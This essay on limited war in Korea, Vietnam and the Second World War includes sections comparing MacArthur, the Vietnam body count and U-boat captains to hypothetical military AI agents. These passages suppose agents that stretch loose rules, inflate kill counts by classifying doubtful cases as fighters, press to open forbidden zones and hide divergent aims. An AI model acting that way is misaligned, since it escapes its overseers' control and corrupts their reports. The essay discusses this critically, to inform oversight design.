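Kawamura classifies Korea as a war in which the United States limited the intensity but failed to limit the participants and the length. To people in Korea, the intensity looked less limited. On 5 November 1950 MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy "every means of communication and every installation, factory, city, and village" between the front and the Yalu. He exempted one port and the hydroelectric plants, and forbade any violation of the border.

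According to the historian Bruce Cumings, the United States dropped 635,000 tons of bombs and another 32,557 tons of napalm on Korea, compared with 503,000 tons of bombs in the whole Pacific theatre of the Second World War. The exemption of the hydroelectric plants from bombing ended in June 1952. By the armistice of 1953, the bombing had destroyed at least half of each of 18 of the North's 22 largest cities, and about three-quarters of Pyongyang, the capital. Some estimates put the war's death toll at more than four million, and lower ones still run into the millions, including about 35,000 Americans.

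The US government limited where the UN commander in Korea could fight and what settlement it would accept, but it did not ask him for moderation within those limits. His 1951 directive, published by the State Department, told him to inflict "the maximum personnel and matériel losses" on enemy forces within Korea and its waters, so long as his own forces remained secure. A limited war can therefore include an instruction to maximize enemy losses, and the people living inside the permitted area bear the consequences.

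In his address to Congress on 19 April 1951, which Past Daily excerpts, MacArthur called it part of Korea's tragedy that the UN had come to save the nation, but confining the war to its territory exposed it to full bombardment while the enemy's sanctuaries were safe. He proposed bombing China as well.

### The case for victory and the case for limits

After the November defeat, MacArthur publicly blamed the restrictions, calling them an unprecedented handicap. Truman responded on 5 December by ordering officials to clear any statement on foreign or military policy before making it. MacArthur kept proposing, through official channels, to blockade and bomb China. By mid-March 1951 Washington was preparing a presidential offer to negotiate, and on 20 March the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that it was coming. Four days later he issued his own statement, in which he belittled China's military power,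 offered to meet the enemy commander, and said that extending the war to China's coast and interior "would doom Red China to the risk of imminent military collapse". Truman then dropped his planned offer to negotiate.

On 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter in which MacArthur recommended "meeting force with maximum counter force" (Truman Library, *Statement by the President*, 1951). Truman consulted his advisers over the next four days and relieved MacArthur on 11 April.

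Truman's official reason was that MacArthur could not give "his wholehearted support" to government and UN policy, and that the law requires commanders to follow policy. The five documents that the White House released in support all concern MacArthur's public statements, not his advance to the border in October. Kawamura writes that MacArthur lost his post for insisting on atomic weapons, but that reason does not appear in the official statement or the released documents.

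Truman defended the policy itself in a broadcast that evening (Teaching American History, *Report to the American People on Korea*, 1951). He argued that the United States was fighting in Korea to prevent a third world war. Bombing Manchuria and China or helping the Chinese Nationalists land on the mainland would, he said, run "a very grave risk" of starting one and tie American forces down in a vast conflict in Asia. He said he had removed MacArthur so that nobody could doubt what the policy was.

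The Senate began hearings in May. MacArthur told the senators that once politics has failed and the military has taken over, the country must trust the military, a view Clausewitz had called contrary to common sense. Asked about the danger of a world war with the Soviet Union, he replied that his responsibilities had been in the Pacific and that others were dealing with the global problem. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that MacArthur's strategy would put the country in "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time", because the main enemy was the Soviet Union. General Vandenberg of the Air Force said his service was too small to bomb China on the necessary scale and still be ready for a larger war. Collins said he supported the dismissal because MacArthur was out of sympathy with the basic policy and had ignored the order to clear his statements.

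MacArthur's strongest point was that limits can prolong a war and waste soldiers' lives, and the war did go on for another two years after his dismissal. Time's *MacArthur v. Truman* reports his later complaint that he was the first American commander denied the right to fight to win. But he never showed that bombing China would have ended the war sooner, or that the Soviet Union would have stayed out.

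The Joint Chiefs were willing to consider MacArthur's measures in some circumstances. The policy of May 1951 called for plans to blockade China, attack targets there and use Nationalist troops, in case China drove the UN out of Korea or attacked elsewhere. According to the National Security Council's *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea*, later plans for heavier operations if the armistice talks failed were still unused more than fifteen months after their approval. The limits held partly because the UN army was no longer losing and because Washington thought Korea itself had little strategic importance. Symington, a senior official who wanted to escalate, told the council in *Recommended Policies and Actions in Light of the Grave World Situation* that the United States was "in a war of survival" and losing it. Truman's policy was based on the view that a wider war would endanger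 the country's survival.

### Who wanted more than the policy allowed?

On one reading, the political system worked. MacArthur, a popular general, wanted a greater victory than President Truman considered worth the risk, and Truman removed him, although doing so badly hurt Truman politically. MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, was more willing to accept limits on the war. In May 1951 his field commander, General Van Fleet, proposed an amphibious landing far up the east coast to trap a large part of the enemy army. Ridgway refused because the target lay beyond the line set by the Joint Chiefs and the gain did not justify the risk.

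This account begins too late. MacArthur stretched his orders furthest in October 1950, when he was winning, and his superiors let it pass because they wanted the same result. He became intolerable to them when the government reduced its aim and he refused to accept the change.

The alternative reading, that the political aim grew with success, explains the autumn of 1950 better, but Truman had approved a conditional crossing of the parallel before Inchon, when the UN army was still penned into a corner of the peninsula. Unification was an old wish, and success changed how seriously officials took the conditions attached to it. Slantchev thinks domestic politics mostly drove the decision to cross. Bandi (2016), an Army officer, argues more generally in the monograph *Decisively Avoiding Defeat* that strategy in limited wars comes out of negotiation between political leaders and commanders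 over means. That describes October 1950 well, because each success strengthened MacArthur's position in the negotiation and the aim moved toward what he believed he could deliver.

### MacArthur and an AI agent

MacArthur most resembles a maximizing agent in his answer about the Pacific. He was responsible for one theatre, and most of the harm from a general war would have fallen outside it. The agent in the border example, scored only on success, has the same fault. MacArthur also read a loosely worded restriction in whatever way gave him the most freedom, as a system scored on results might read a badly specified rule. Washington relied on the man it was trying to restrain for most of what it knew about the front. It stopped the first raid on the bridges because a subordinate reported separately. A government that lets one AI system both run operations and report on them would need a similar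 independent source, and it might have much less than three and a half hours to act.

But MacArthur was a poor maximizer in that he obeyed his orders at the border, even as he fought them in messages and newspapers. When he learned of his dismissal, he immediately had his staff telephone Ridgway to arrange the change of command. Truman could remove him with a short message because MacArthur, his staff and his army all accepted the president's right to do it. Designers would have to build that acceptance into an AI agent and find a way to check that it was there. MacArthur's public protests also showed Washington that his aim differed from its own, whereas an AI system with a different aim might give no such warning.

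Other differences could make an AI system easier to remove than MacArthur. Truman discussed removing him as early as August 1950 but hesitated for months. He later said that he held back in December so as not to seem to punish a man for losing a battle. In April Marshall worried that Congress might hold up military spending if MacArthur was dismissed. An AI system has no party or cheering crowds behind it, so a government could switch it off with less political backlash, provided that its forces could still fight without it. Replacing it with a fresh copy might achieve less, however, because the copy would pursue the same score, whereas Ridgway brought his own judgement to the command.

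Obedience to orders would not have stopped the advance into North Korea in October 1950. An agent that followed the September directive to the letter might have halted and asked for instructions when China first threatened to intervene, but Truman and the Joint Chiefs did not believe the threat and would have told it to continue.

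## The Vietnam War: controlled bombing and the body count

Fifteen years after Chinese troops crossed the Yalu, President Lyndon Johnson was at war in Vietnam, which, like Korea, borders China. He intended to keep tighter control over his forces than Truman had. *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* (Rosen, 1982) recounts that he told General William Westmoreland, his commander in South Vietnam, "I hope you don't pull a MacArthur on me." Vietnam had split in 1954 into a communist North and an American-backed South, and the North was supporting guerrillas in the South, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong. The United States wanted to save the South, not to overthrow the North. "We do have a limited objective, and that's why our targeting is limited," said Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense.

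His remark describes the bombing of the North, which officials in Washington controlled target by target. They set no comparable limit on the army fighting on the ground in the South, which measured its progress by counting enemy dead.

### How Washington chose the targets

Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, lasted from March 1965 until the autumn of 1968. *The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of the Pentagon Papers (a secret Defense Department history that leaked in 1971), describes how Washington controlled the bombing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept a master list of major targets, which grew from 94 to 236 during 1965. Washington accepted bombing proposals only in weekly packages, and later in two-week ones. Senior officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House reviewed each package, considering the nature and location of each target,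 the weight of the attack and the risk to civilians. They discouraged longer campaign plans because these would have given commanders more latitude.

Large areas stayed off limits to bombing. In 1965 these included everything within 30 nautical miles of the centre of Hanoi, the capital, and within 10 of Haiphong, the main port, as well as a strip 25 to 30 miles deep along the Chinese border. The CIA estimated that the restrictions protected almost 80 per cent of the North's modern industry and 75 per cent of its people.

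Washington controlled most of the flying less closely. On "armed reconnaissance" missions, pilots looked for trucks, trains and boats, and attacked what they found. Officials set the permitted areas, the types of target and a weekly ceiling, which reached 600 sorties (one flight by one aircraft) in October 1965. These missions made up about three-quarters of that year's attack sorties. Admiral Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, complained that only 1 per cent of some 81,000 sorties in 1966 had gone to the numbered targets on the Joint Chiefs' list.

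Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns that restricting the targets kept him in control of the war and gave him time to ease off if China threatened to retaliate. Tight political control spread well beyond the bombing. By 1968, according to Rosen, Westmoreland needed special authorisation to fire anti-personnel shells in defence of the besieged base at Khe Sanh.

### Gradual pressure

In November 1964 a working group under William Bundy, a State Department official, prepared three options. The first was to continue as before, with reprisals for attacks on Americans. The second, nicknamed "the full squeeze", was to bomb systematically and increasingly heavily, mine the harbours and refuse to negotiate until the North gave in. The third was to increase the pressure slowly while offering to stop and talk. Johnson's policy came closest to the third. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in an article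 excerpted in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, traces this approach to Schelling's theory of war as bargaining.

Officials apparently accepted the military's view that gradual bombing would put less pressure on Hanoi than all-out bombing. They still preferred gradual bombing because an all-out campaign might bring in China and would signal a far larger aim than they had. McNamara wrote in July 1965 that the pressure at any time depended on the threat of future destruction, not on the current level of bombing. The factories around Hanoi and Haiphong had to survive for the threat to work, and officials spoke of not wanting to "kill the hostage". His assistant John McNaughton described the method in one pencilled word, "ratchet". A pause would briefly ease the pressure before the bombing increased again. The longest pause of the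 first two years began on Christmas Eve 1965, lasted 37 days, and produced no talks.

Hanoi valued its industry less than Washington supposed. Modern industry produced about 12 per cent of a national product of $1.6 billion, or roughly $190 million a year, and the North's leaders were prepared to lose it to unite the country. In Clausewitz's terms, the Americans had estimated the enemy's means fairly well but misjudged his will. The Pentagon Papers call the idea that threatening this industry would make Hanoi quit "a colossal misjudgment", though a plausible one at the time.

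### What the bombing achieved

The CIA's figures for the first two years show the effort growing faster than the damage.

| | 1965 (ten months) | 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties of all kinds | 55,000 | 148,000 |
| Tons of bombs | 33,000 | 128,000 |
| American aircraft lost | 171 | 318 |
| Direct cost to the United States | $460 million | $1,247 million |
| Damage to North Vietnam | $70 million | $130 million |
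| Cost of inflicting $1 of damage | $6.60 | $9.60 |
| Casualties in North Vietnam (about 80 per cent civilian) | 13,000 | 23,000–24,000 |

In 1966 the North's allies sent it $730 million in economic and military aid, more than five times the value of the damage from the bombing. The war in the South needed very few supplies from the North. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study, cites a government estimate of 10 to 15 truckloads a day. It concludes that the bombing met only one of its five goals, which was to inflict heavy losses on the North. Those losses included an estimated 52,000 civilian deaths. The bombing did not stop the supplies, break Hanoi's will or force a settlement, and it raised morale in the South only briefly.

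The strikes on oil storage were the best test of a heavier campaign. The Joint Chiefs asked for them in November 1965, arguing that losing oil would hurt the North's transport more than losing any other target. Johnson let the strikes begin on 29 June 1966, after months of debate and several postponements, one because of a press leak. Within about a month they had destroyed 70 per cent of the North's large storage tanks, but the North never ran short. It had spread its oil among small sites, and tankers unloaded oil into barges or delivered it in drums.

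Supporters of heavier bombing blamed the delay, with some justification, because North Vietnam had dispersed oil storage in place before the bombers destroyed most of the tanks. But an earlier strike would still have been against a country that needed little oil and could import it in drums.

That November, McNamara explained to Johnson in a draft memorandum why additional sorties were achieving so little. Air attack had forced trucks to travel at night and tied down some 300,000 extra people on the supply routes, but a much smaller bombing effort had already achieved both. Only the losses of vehicles and cargo still rose roughly in step with the number of sorties. An air force that judged itself by trucks destroyed would therefore have seen no reason to stop, even though these losses made no noticeable difference to the fighting in the South.

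Although Washington chose the targets, the bombing still conflicted with diplomacy. In December 1966 aircraft struck an authorised rail yard and vehicle depot near Hanoi just as the North seemed to be putting out a peace feeler through Poland. The talks never took place. Johnson then banned attacks within ten miles of Hanoi unless he approved them himself.

Johnson loosened other limits under pressure from the military and Congress. In 1967 American aircraft attacked the North's main steelworks, Haiphong's power plants and several fighter airfields for the first time. He never mined Haiphong harbour or invaded the North. China did not send an army into battle, although an estimated 40,000 Chinese helped maintain the North's roads and railways. The limits were mainly meant to prevent a wider war, and they may have done so, but nobody can show that China would have fought if Johnson had gone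 further.

### The crossover point

Because Johnson would not allow an invasion of the North, Westmoreland had to find a way to win inside the South. He chose attrition. *Crossover Points*, a page on a veterans' website, quotes the soldier and historian Dave Palmer, who compared this to killing a tree by "plucking leaves faster than new ones could sprout". The idea can be written as

change in enemy strength = replacements − losses

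Past the "crossover point", the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them, and its army would shrink. A limit on where the US Army could fight had helped push it to seek enemy deaths without any upper limit, since each one appeared to bring the crossover point closer.

Westmoreland believed he had reached the crossover point in March 1967. In a draft memorandum to Johnson that May, McNamara put enemy deaths at 1,500 to 2,000 a week and enemy strength at 287,000 and levelling off. In late 1967 the administration brought Westmoreland home to reassure the public, and he told journalists that "the end begins to come into view", as DocsTeach's *Reporters Question General Westmoreland* records. At the end of January 1968 the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese launched the Tet offensive, attacking all the major towns and cities of the South.

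The North Vietnamese and Viet Cong attacked in force again in May and August 1968. Their losses that year were exceptionally heavy, but official figures that Rosen cites put them at 291,000 and replacements at 298,000, so their strength still rose by about 7,000.

Analysts at the Pentagon had already seen why attrition might fail. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints their monthly studies. In May 1967 they examined detailed accounts of 56 firefights from the year before. The enemy had ambushed or assaulted the Americans in 37 of them, and had willingly stood and fought in 47. If the enemy chose most of the fights, he could also roughly control his losses.

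A second study, in 1968, compared enemy and American deaths with the pace of operations on each side. The number of enemy attacks accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in both death rates, while the pace of American and allied operations had little or no relation to either. The analysts called the statistics tentative on their own, but the results fitted what senior officers were saying about enemy forces disappearing when they did not want to fight. The analysts estimated that the enemy could keep fighting for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968.

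Official planners had read the figures more hopefully. In early 1967, according to the Pentagon Papers, they took the growth of large operations as a sign that the United States could keep up such activity indefinitely, and thought it was wearing the enemy down.

### What the count did to the army

Enemy dead served as a countable proxy for the political objective, a South Vietnam that could govern and defend itself. The units that did the killing also counted the dead, and headquarters had few ways to check their counts. The analysts in Thayer reviewed the reports of 77 operations in 1966 and could determine how the enemy losses had occurred for only 3,600 of 9,458 men. The reports left the rest unexplained or described them too vaguely. Washington could not have told if anyone had invented the numbers, though these gaps do not show that anyone did.

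Operation Speedy Express suggests how a body count could include civilians, since a dead farmer raised the total if the unit reported him as a guerrilla. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the Army's 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the crowded Mekong Delta. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Some guerrillas carried no weapon and others hid theirs, but the Army's inspector general later concluded privately that the operation might have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

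The body count also favoured large sweeps through the countryside over keeping troops in a village to protect it. A sweep produces a number even if the guerrillas return the next day, while troops who keep guerrillas out of a village may kill very few people, however much good they do. The count made it easier to see the sweeps as a success, but it was not the only reason for them. In 1962, before Westmoreland took command, American advisers were already complaining that the South Vietnamese army ran too many sweeps. Westmoreland also feared that a large enemy force would wipe out small patrols, as had happened to the South Vietnamese in 1964.

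Officers eager for contact could also walk into traps. In seven of the 56 firefights, American units advanced on what looked like stragglers or an unprepared enemy and met well-hidden troops. The analysts thought the apparent opportunity might have been a lure.

### Rosen's critique

Rosen blames much of this on limited-war theory. He argues that Osgood and Schelling treated war as a form of bargaining and showed little interest in how armies fight. Officials who had absorbed this approach asked what each deployment would signal to Hanoi but neglected to ask what it would do on the battlefield. In 1964 Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, complained that planners were thinking too much about the damage they would do in the North and too little about the signal they would send. Westmoreland says McNaughton scoffed at the idea that the North would use its new anti-aircraft missiles,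 but Rosen notes that this story seems to be second-hand.

In March 1965 Maxwell Taylor, then ambassador in Saigon, asked Washington how it wanted to use the troops it was about to send, and proposed a 60-day trial with the first Marines. He got no answer, and less than a month later Washington authorised 82,000 men. McNamara had once estimated that the United States could spare 208,000 men. By late 1967 it had authorised 525,000, and Rosen could find no document that justified the figures as the numbers rose. In his view, Johnson intervened in countless small decisions because he could not make the major decisions about the army's mission and the resources it could have.

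Johnson finally refused to go past 525,000 troops, because more would have meant calling up the reserves. This firm limit forced Westmoreland to choose, and he drew up a plan to hand more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese. Rosen calls this better than nothing.

Rosen wants political leaders to set a clear mission and a clear limit, then leave the methods to commanders in the field. This would have answered Taylor's question, but delegation has its own dangers. One of Rosen's models of good tactical adaptation is General Julian Ewell, who pursued guerrillas in the Mekong Delta with fast-moving small units and commanded the 9th Division during most of Speedy Express.

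### Would more force have won?

Colonel Harry Summers, who had fought in Korea and Vietnam, made the best-known military critique in *On Strategy* (1982). He argued that the United States lost the war despite winning its battles because it neglected Clausewitz. Johnson never asked Congress for a declaration of war or tried to rally the public behind one. The Pentagon's methods of analysis were suited to preparing for war but not to fighting it. The army concentrated on guerrillas and nation-building in the South, although Summers saw the North as its real enemy. He blamed the generals as much as the politicians, because he thought the generals should have insisted on a proper strategy.

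*The Development of the American Theory of Limited War, 1945-63* (Cannon, 1989) quotes an article in which Summers also complained that the Army had changed the meaning of limited war. Army manuals had defined limited war by its political objectives until the early 1960s, when they began to define it by its means. Osgood could have agreed with the complaint, since he had called the limitation of objectives decisive. Cannon, an Army major, concedes part of the charge but defends the theorists. He opens with Osgood's warning that a single war is a poor test of any theory because so many things shape the result.

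Summers is persuasive about the missing strategy, but less so if he is read as claiming that greater force would have brought victory. The foreword to Van Staaveren's Air Force history (2002) says the service had never operated with "so many restraints and to so little effect", which is true but does not show that the restraints caused the failure. The restrictions eased in 1967, and the results hardly improved. Rosen, though critical of Johnson's civilian officials, agrees that the full bombing plan would not have ended the war on American terms. Invading the North might have cut off the supplies at their source, but it would have risked war with China over a goal that Washington had never valued so highly.

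In 1972 President Richard Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours and bombed the North far more freely than before. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, finds that the three air campaigns against the North differed significantly in their political effect, and that Rolling Thunder contributed little. But looser limits on bombing may not fully explain the difference. By 1972 the North had launched a conventional invasion with tanks and artillery, which needed far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas did and so made it more vulnerable to bombing. The United States also now wanted mainly to leave, which was a smaller aim than before.

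### The Weinberger and Powell doctrines

The American military came out of Vietnam distrusting gradual, restricted war. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger turned this distrust into a set of tests for using force in November 1984, a year after a bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen on a peacekeeping mission with no clear purpose. He said the United States should fight only for vital interests, as a last resort and with public support. It should have clearly defined political and military objectives, and keep checking that its forces matched them. It should also commit troops wholeheartedly, with the intention of winning, or not commit them at all. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Colin Powell, Weinberger's former military assistant, added a demand for a plausible exit. He also wanted decisive force to end a war quickly.

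Both doctrines keep Clausewitz's demand for a political object but change what is limited. Johnson had limited the means and left the military mission vague, whereas Weinberger and Powell wanted leaders to be strict in deciding whether to fight and for what purpose, then to place few restraints on the army until it had achieved that purpose. The Gulf War, the one success among Kawamura's six cases, suited this approach well because the object was to expel Iraq's army from Kuwait, and it was easy to see when that had happened. George Shultz, the secretary of state, objected that diplomacy would suffer if enemies knew the United States would not fight small wars. The doctrines also offer little help when decisive force might bring in another great power, as Johnson had to consider in Vietnam.

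### Limited targets and an unlimited score

Suppose an air force gave an AI agent rules like those of Rolling Thunder, with forbidden zones and approved types of target, and scored it on the number of enemy fighters or vehicles destroyed. The agent could follow every rule and still waste lives for years. The zones would limit where it could strike, but it would have no reason to stop striking elsewhere. A cap on effort, like the weekly limit on armed reconnaissance, would do more to restrain it than another forbidden zone.

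If the agent also decided who counted as a fighter, it could raise its score by counting doubtful cases as fighters. It could do this without lying, because training that rewards a higher count would tend to favour a looser classification. An independent source of reports, like the one that alerted Washington to the Yalu bridge raid, would therefore be even more necessary. An enemy who learned what the agent was looking for could also deceive it with decoys, as the Viet Cong may have lured American platoons.

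The score would also create pressure to open the forbidden zones. Every zone would contain targets that could raise the count, and an agent that drafted target lists would keep proposing them, as Sharp and the Joint Chiefs did. Officials would then see a rising count, a disappointing war and a list of attractive targets still off limits. Under similar pressure, Johnson approved targets that had been off limits several times in 1967, although he doubted his generals. The counts of targets struck in the 2026 war on Iran make it similarly easy to mistake activity for success.

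Rosen suggests that Washington could have given Westmoreland the mission of stopping the enemy from operating large units in the South, so that the work against the guerrillas could go on. An agent with that goal could count a day without any deaths as a success, and outsiders could check whether large units were still operating. This would remove most of the incentive to raise the body count. Political leaders would still have to decide how many lives and how much money the goal was worth, a decision Johnson's government avoided until it had nearly run out of troops.

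## Wars for survival and the nuclear threat

Neither Korea nor Vietnam threatened the existence of the United States, so both are weak evidence of what governments do when they think their state may be destroyed. The Second World War is a harder test. Before it began, Britain and Germany had accepted limits on submarine attacks, the bombing of civilians and poison gas. The first two limits collapsed during the war, but neither country used gas against the other before Germany surrendered, even though by then the Nazi regime had nothing left to lose.

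### From leaflets to firestorms

For the first eight months of the war, British bombers mostly attacked warships and dropped leaflets over German cities. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) dates their first strategic raid to the night of 11–12 May 1940, when they hit the town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. Germany had just invaded France and the Low Countries. On 15 May the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany.

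Hitler did not retaliate in kind for months, and he reportedly dismissed the early raids as the work of someone who had lost his head. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and dropped their bombs on the city, killing four people. Hitler was furious and sent the crews to the infantry. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set off for Berlin. In September the German air force began the Blitz, which killed more than 40,000 British civilians by the following May.

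Britain was in real danger that summer. France had fallen, and the British army could not return to the continent. Churchill wrote in July that he saw no way to win without "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". Some historians think he bombed Berlin to draw the Germans away from British fighter bases, which Britain needed to survive. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, and in July Churchill was already interested in bombing Berlin.

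The bombers could not hit small targets. In August 1941 the Butt Report, an official study of photographs, found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. But they could usually hit a large city. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially that of industrial workers. By then the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting on Britain's side.

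At the Casablanca conference in January 1943, President Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. He wanted to reassure Stalin that his allies would not make a separate peace, and to prevent Germans from claiming, as many had after 1918, that their army had never really lost. In Clausewitz's terms, this committed the Allies to a war of overthrow. It also made Clausewitz's stopping rule hard to apply, because the Allies had ruled out any lesser settlement.

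In Japan, American bombers began with daylight raids on aircraft factories, but high winds and cloud made the raids ineffective. General Curtis LeMay then sent the bombers in low at night with incendiary bombs. On 9–10 March 1945 they burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo, and over the following months they burned large parts of more than 60 other cities.

| Attack | Deaths (estimates) | Attacker's danger of losing the war |
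|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 25–26 August 1940 | Very few, if any | Serious |
| Hamburg, July 1943 | About 37,000 | Slight |
| Dresden, February 1945 | Up to 25,000 | None |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 80,000–100,000 | None |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | 110,000–210,000 | None |

Estimates of all German deaths from the bombing range from about 350,000 to 600,000. Nearly all died after Britain's worst danger had passed. Fear for national survival helps explain why Britain gave up its restraint in 1940 and put so much of its industry into heavy bombers, but it cannot explain the bombing of Hamburg, let alone Tokyo. By then the Allies had the aircraft, their own men were dying in large numbers, and they wanted to end the war sooner. A government that abandons a limit in an emergency may not restore it when the emergency ends. In March 1945 Churchill suggested reviewing the policy of bombing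 German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror", partly because the Allies would soon have to run a ruined country. The air staff objected, and he softened the wording.

### Why the ban on gas held

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of chemical weapons, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect it when war broke out. Few people expected the pledges to last, since both countries had used gas in the previous war and were preparing to use it again. But neither used it against the other in battle, though Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered Jews and others with gas in its extermination camps.

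Both sides had several pretexts for using gas. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed several Germans. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors concluded that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen and took no action. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Legro writes that about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them poisoned by the water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports and prepared a statement calling the release an accident.

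Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for this restraint, and it must be part of the answer. The British ignored Japanese gas attacks in China in 1942 because India was vulnerable to gas. But Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate with ordinary bombs. Schelling's point about limits that differ in kind helps explain the difference. Anyone could tell whether an army was using gas, but a rule against bombing civilians became unclear as soon as a bomber aiming at a factory hit the houses next to it.

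Legro attributes the difference mainly to the armed forces' beliefs about the right way to fight, which he calls organizational culture. German officers wanted fast, mobile offensives, and gas would have clogged their supply lines. British officers disliked the civilian chemists and technical complications that gas involved. In 1944 Britain's air force did not want to carry gas in place of explosives and incendiaries. Bombing cities, by contrast, had been central to its thinking since the 1920s, while the German air force mainly prepared to support the army.

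To test this explanation, Legro took all his cases from the same war, so that differences in stakes could not explain the results. He compared seven situations involving British and German submarines, bombers and gas, and asked whether each of four theories would predict an accident or escalation. Organizational culture fitted all seven outcomes. The traditional theory of military organizations, which expects all armed forces to favour escalation, fitted three. Clausewitz's friction and the security dilemma, in which each side arms or strikes out of fear of the other, fitted two each. Legro both proposed the theory that did best and judged the cases, and seven cases from two countries cannot settle the question. Still, they make it hard to argue that high stakes alone decide which limits survive.

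Culture would probably not have preserved the ban on gas if Germany had invaded Britain. In the summer of 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on the landing beaches, and Churchill supported the plan. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, he asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using gas on German cities, and they advised against using it.

When Germany reached the point of collapse, its armed forces became more careful with chemical weapons. In February 1945 they ordered chemical stocks moved away from the advancing enemy, not destroyed, to avoid giving the Allies a pretext. That April, after an accident at a depot contaminated the surrounding countryside, the high command wanted to tell the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro cites another historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and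 that his officers did not carry them out. If so, the officers kept to a limit that their political leader was trying to break, the opposite of what happened in Korea.

### Orders against training

The submarine cases are the most relevant to AI. International rules forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first making the people on board safe. Hitler wanted to avoid war with Britain and America, so his navy gave its U-boat captains strict orders to obey the rules and repeated them on 3 September 1939. That evening, 250 miles north-west of Ireland, the U-boat captain Joseph Lemp torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people. He claimed he had mistaken her for an armed cruiser that was zigzagging without lights. She was neither zigzagging nor unlit, and in the clear weather he was close enough to see that she had lifeboats and no guns.

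The German navy had trained Lemp to attack shipping aggressively but had not trained its crews to distinguish permitted from forbidden targets, so it had to explain the rules to them on the eve of war. Karl Dönitz, who had trained the crews, was the only senior leader who suspected that one of his captains had sunk the ship. Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took countermeasures, which German submariners then cited as grounds for dropping the rules. By October Germany had largely stopped following them against Britain.

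British submariners had learned to hunt warships. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards, surfaced, and ordered her to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft drove the submarine off, and the liner escaped. The *Bremen* was carrying troops and would have been a legal target.

An AI agent trained to find and destroy targets, then given a list of exceptions just before deployment, would be in Lemp's position. It might follow the list in clear cases and lean towards attacking in doubtful ones. Designers who want the agent to respect a limit would do better to train it on that limit from the start, with many examples in which it showed lawful restraint and lost a target as a result.

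### When states target civilians

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, the political scientist Alexander Downes (2006) analysed interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 and found two main causes of attacks on civilians. One is desperation in long wars of attrition, when states become anxious to win and to reduce their own losses. The other is a plan to annex territory whose inhabitants may resist or rebel later. His case study of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which aimed to starve the population.

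Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants in a war. His results give some support to the idea that leaders who answer to voters want to spare their own soldiers. In his later book, Downes found that the treatment of civilians tends to get worse as a war goes on. Kinsella (2008), in the review *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, counts this finding among his most substantial contributions. In Downes's account, leaders' descriptions of the enemy as barbaric usually follow severe fighting rather than cause it. Kinsella thinks Downes's idea of identity is too simple, partly because Downes takes for granted who counts as a civilian.

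Valentino, Huth and Croco (2011), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians on purpose in the wars of 1900 to 2003. A government that signs a treaty on military AI may therefore drop the treaty's restrictions when a war goes badly.

In Downes's sense, a state can be desperate even when its existence is not threatened. The United States was in no danger of destruction in 1945, but it wanted to defeat Japan without an invasion that might have killed many Americans. Any long war with heavy losses could create similar pressure to lift limits on AI agents. By contrast, Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies did not deliberately target civilians in the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq because they won quickly. A government that expects its AI agents to win quickly may find it easy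 to promise restraint before a war but harder to keep that promise if the war drags on.

### Supreme emergency

The philosopher Michael Walzer tried to define when a threat to survival could justify killing civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill and gave it two conditions. The danger must be close and of an unusual and horrifying kind, worse than an ordinary military defeat. He thought Nazi rule over Europe would have met the second condition. Britain might therefore have been justified in bombing German cities while it stood alone with no other way to fight back, but not from 1942 onwards, when most of the bombing took place. Walzer rejected the atomic bombing of Japan because the United States could have offered terms instead of demanding unconditional surrender. He held that leaders who order such attacks do wrong and bear the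 guilt, even in a true emergency.

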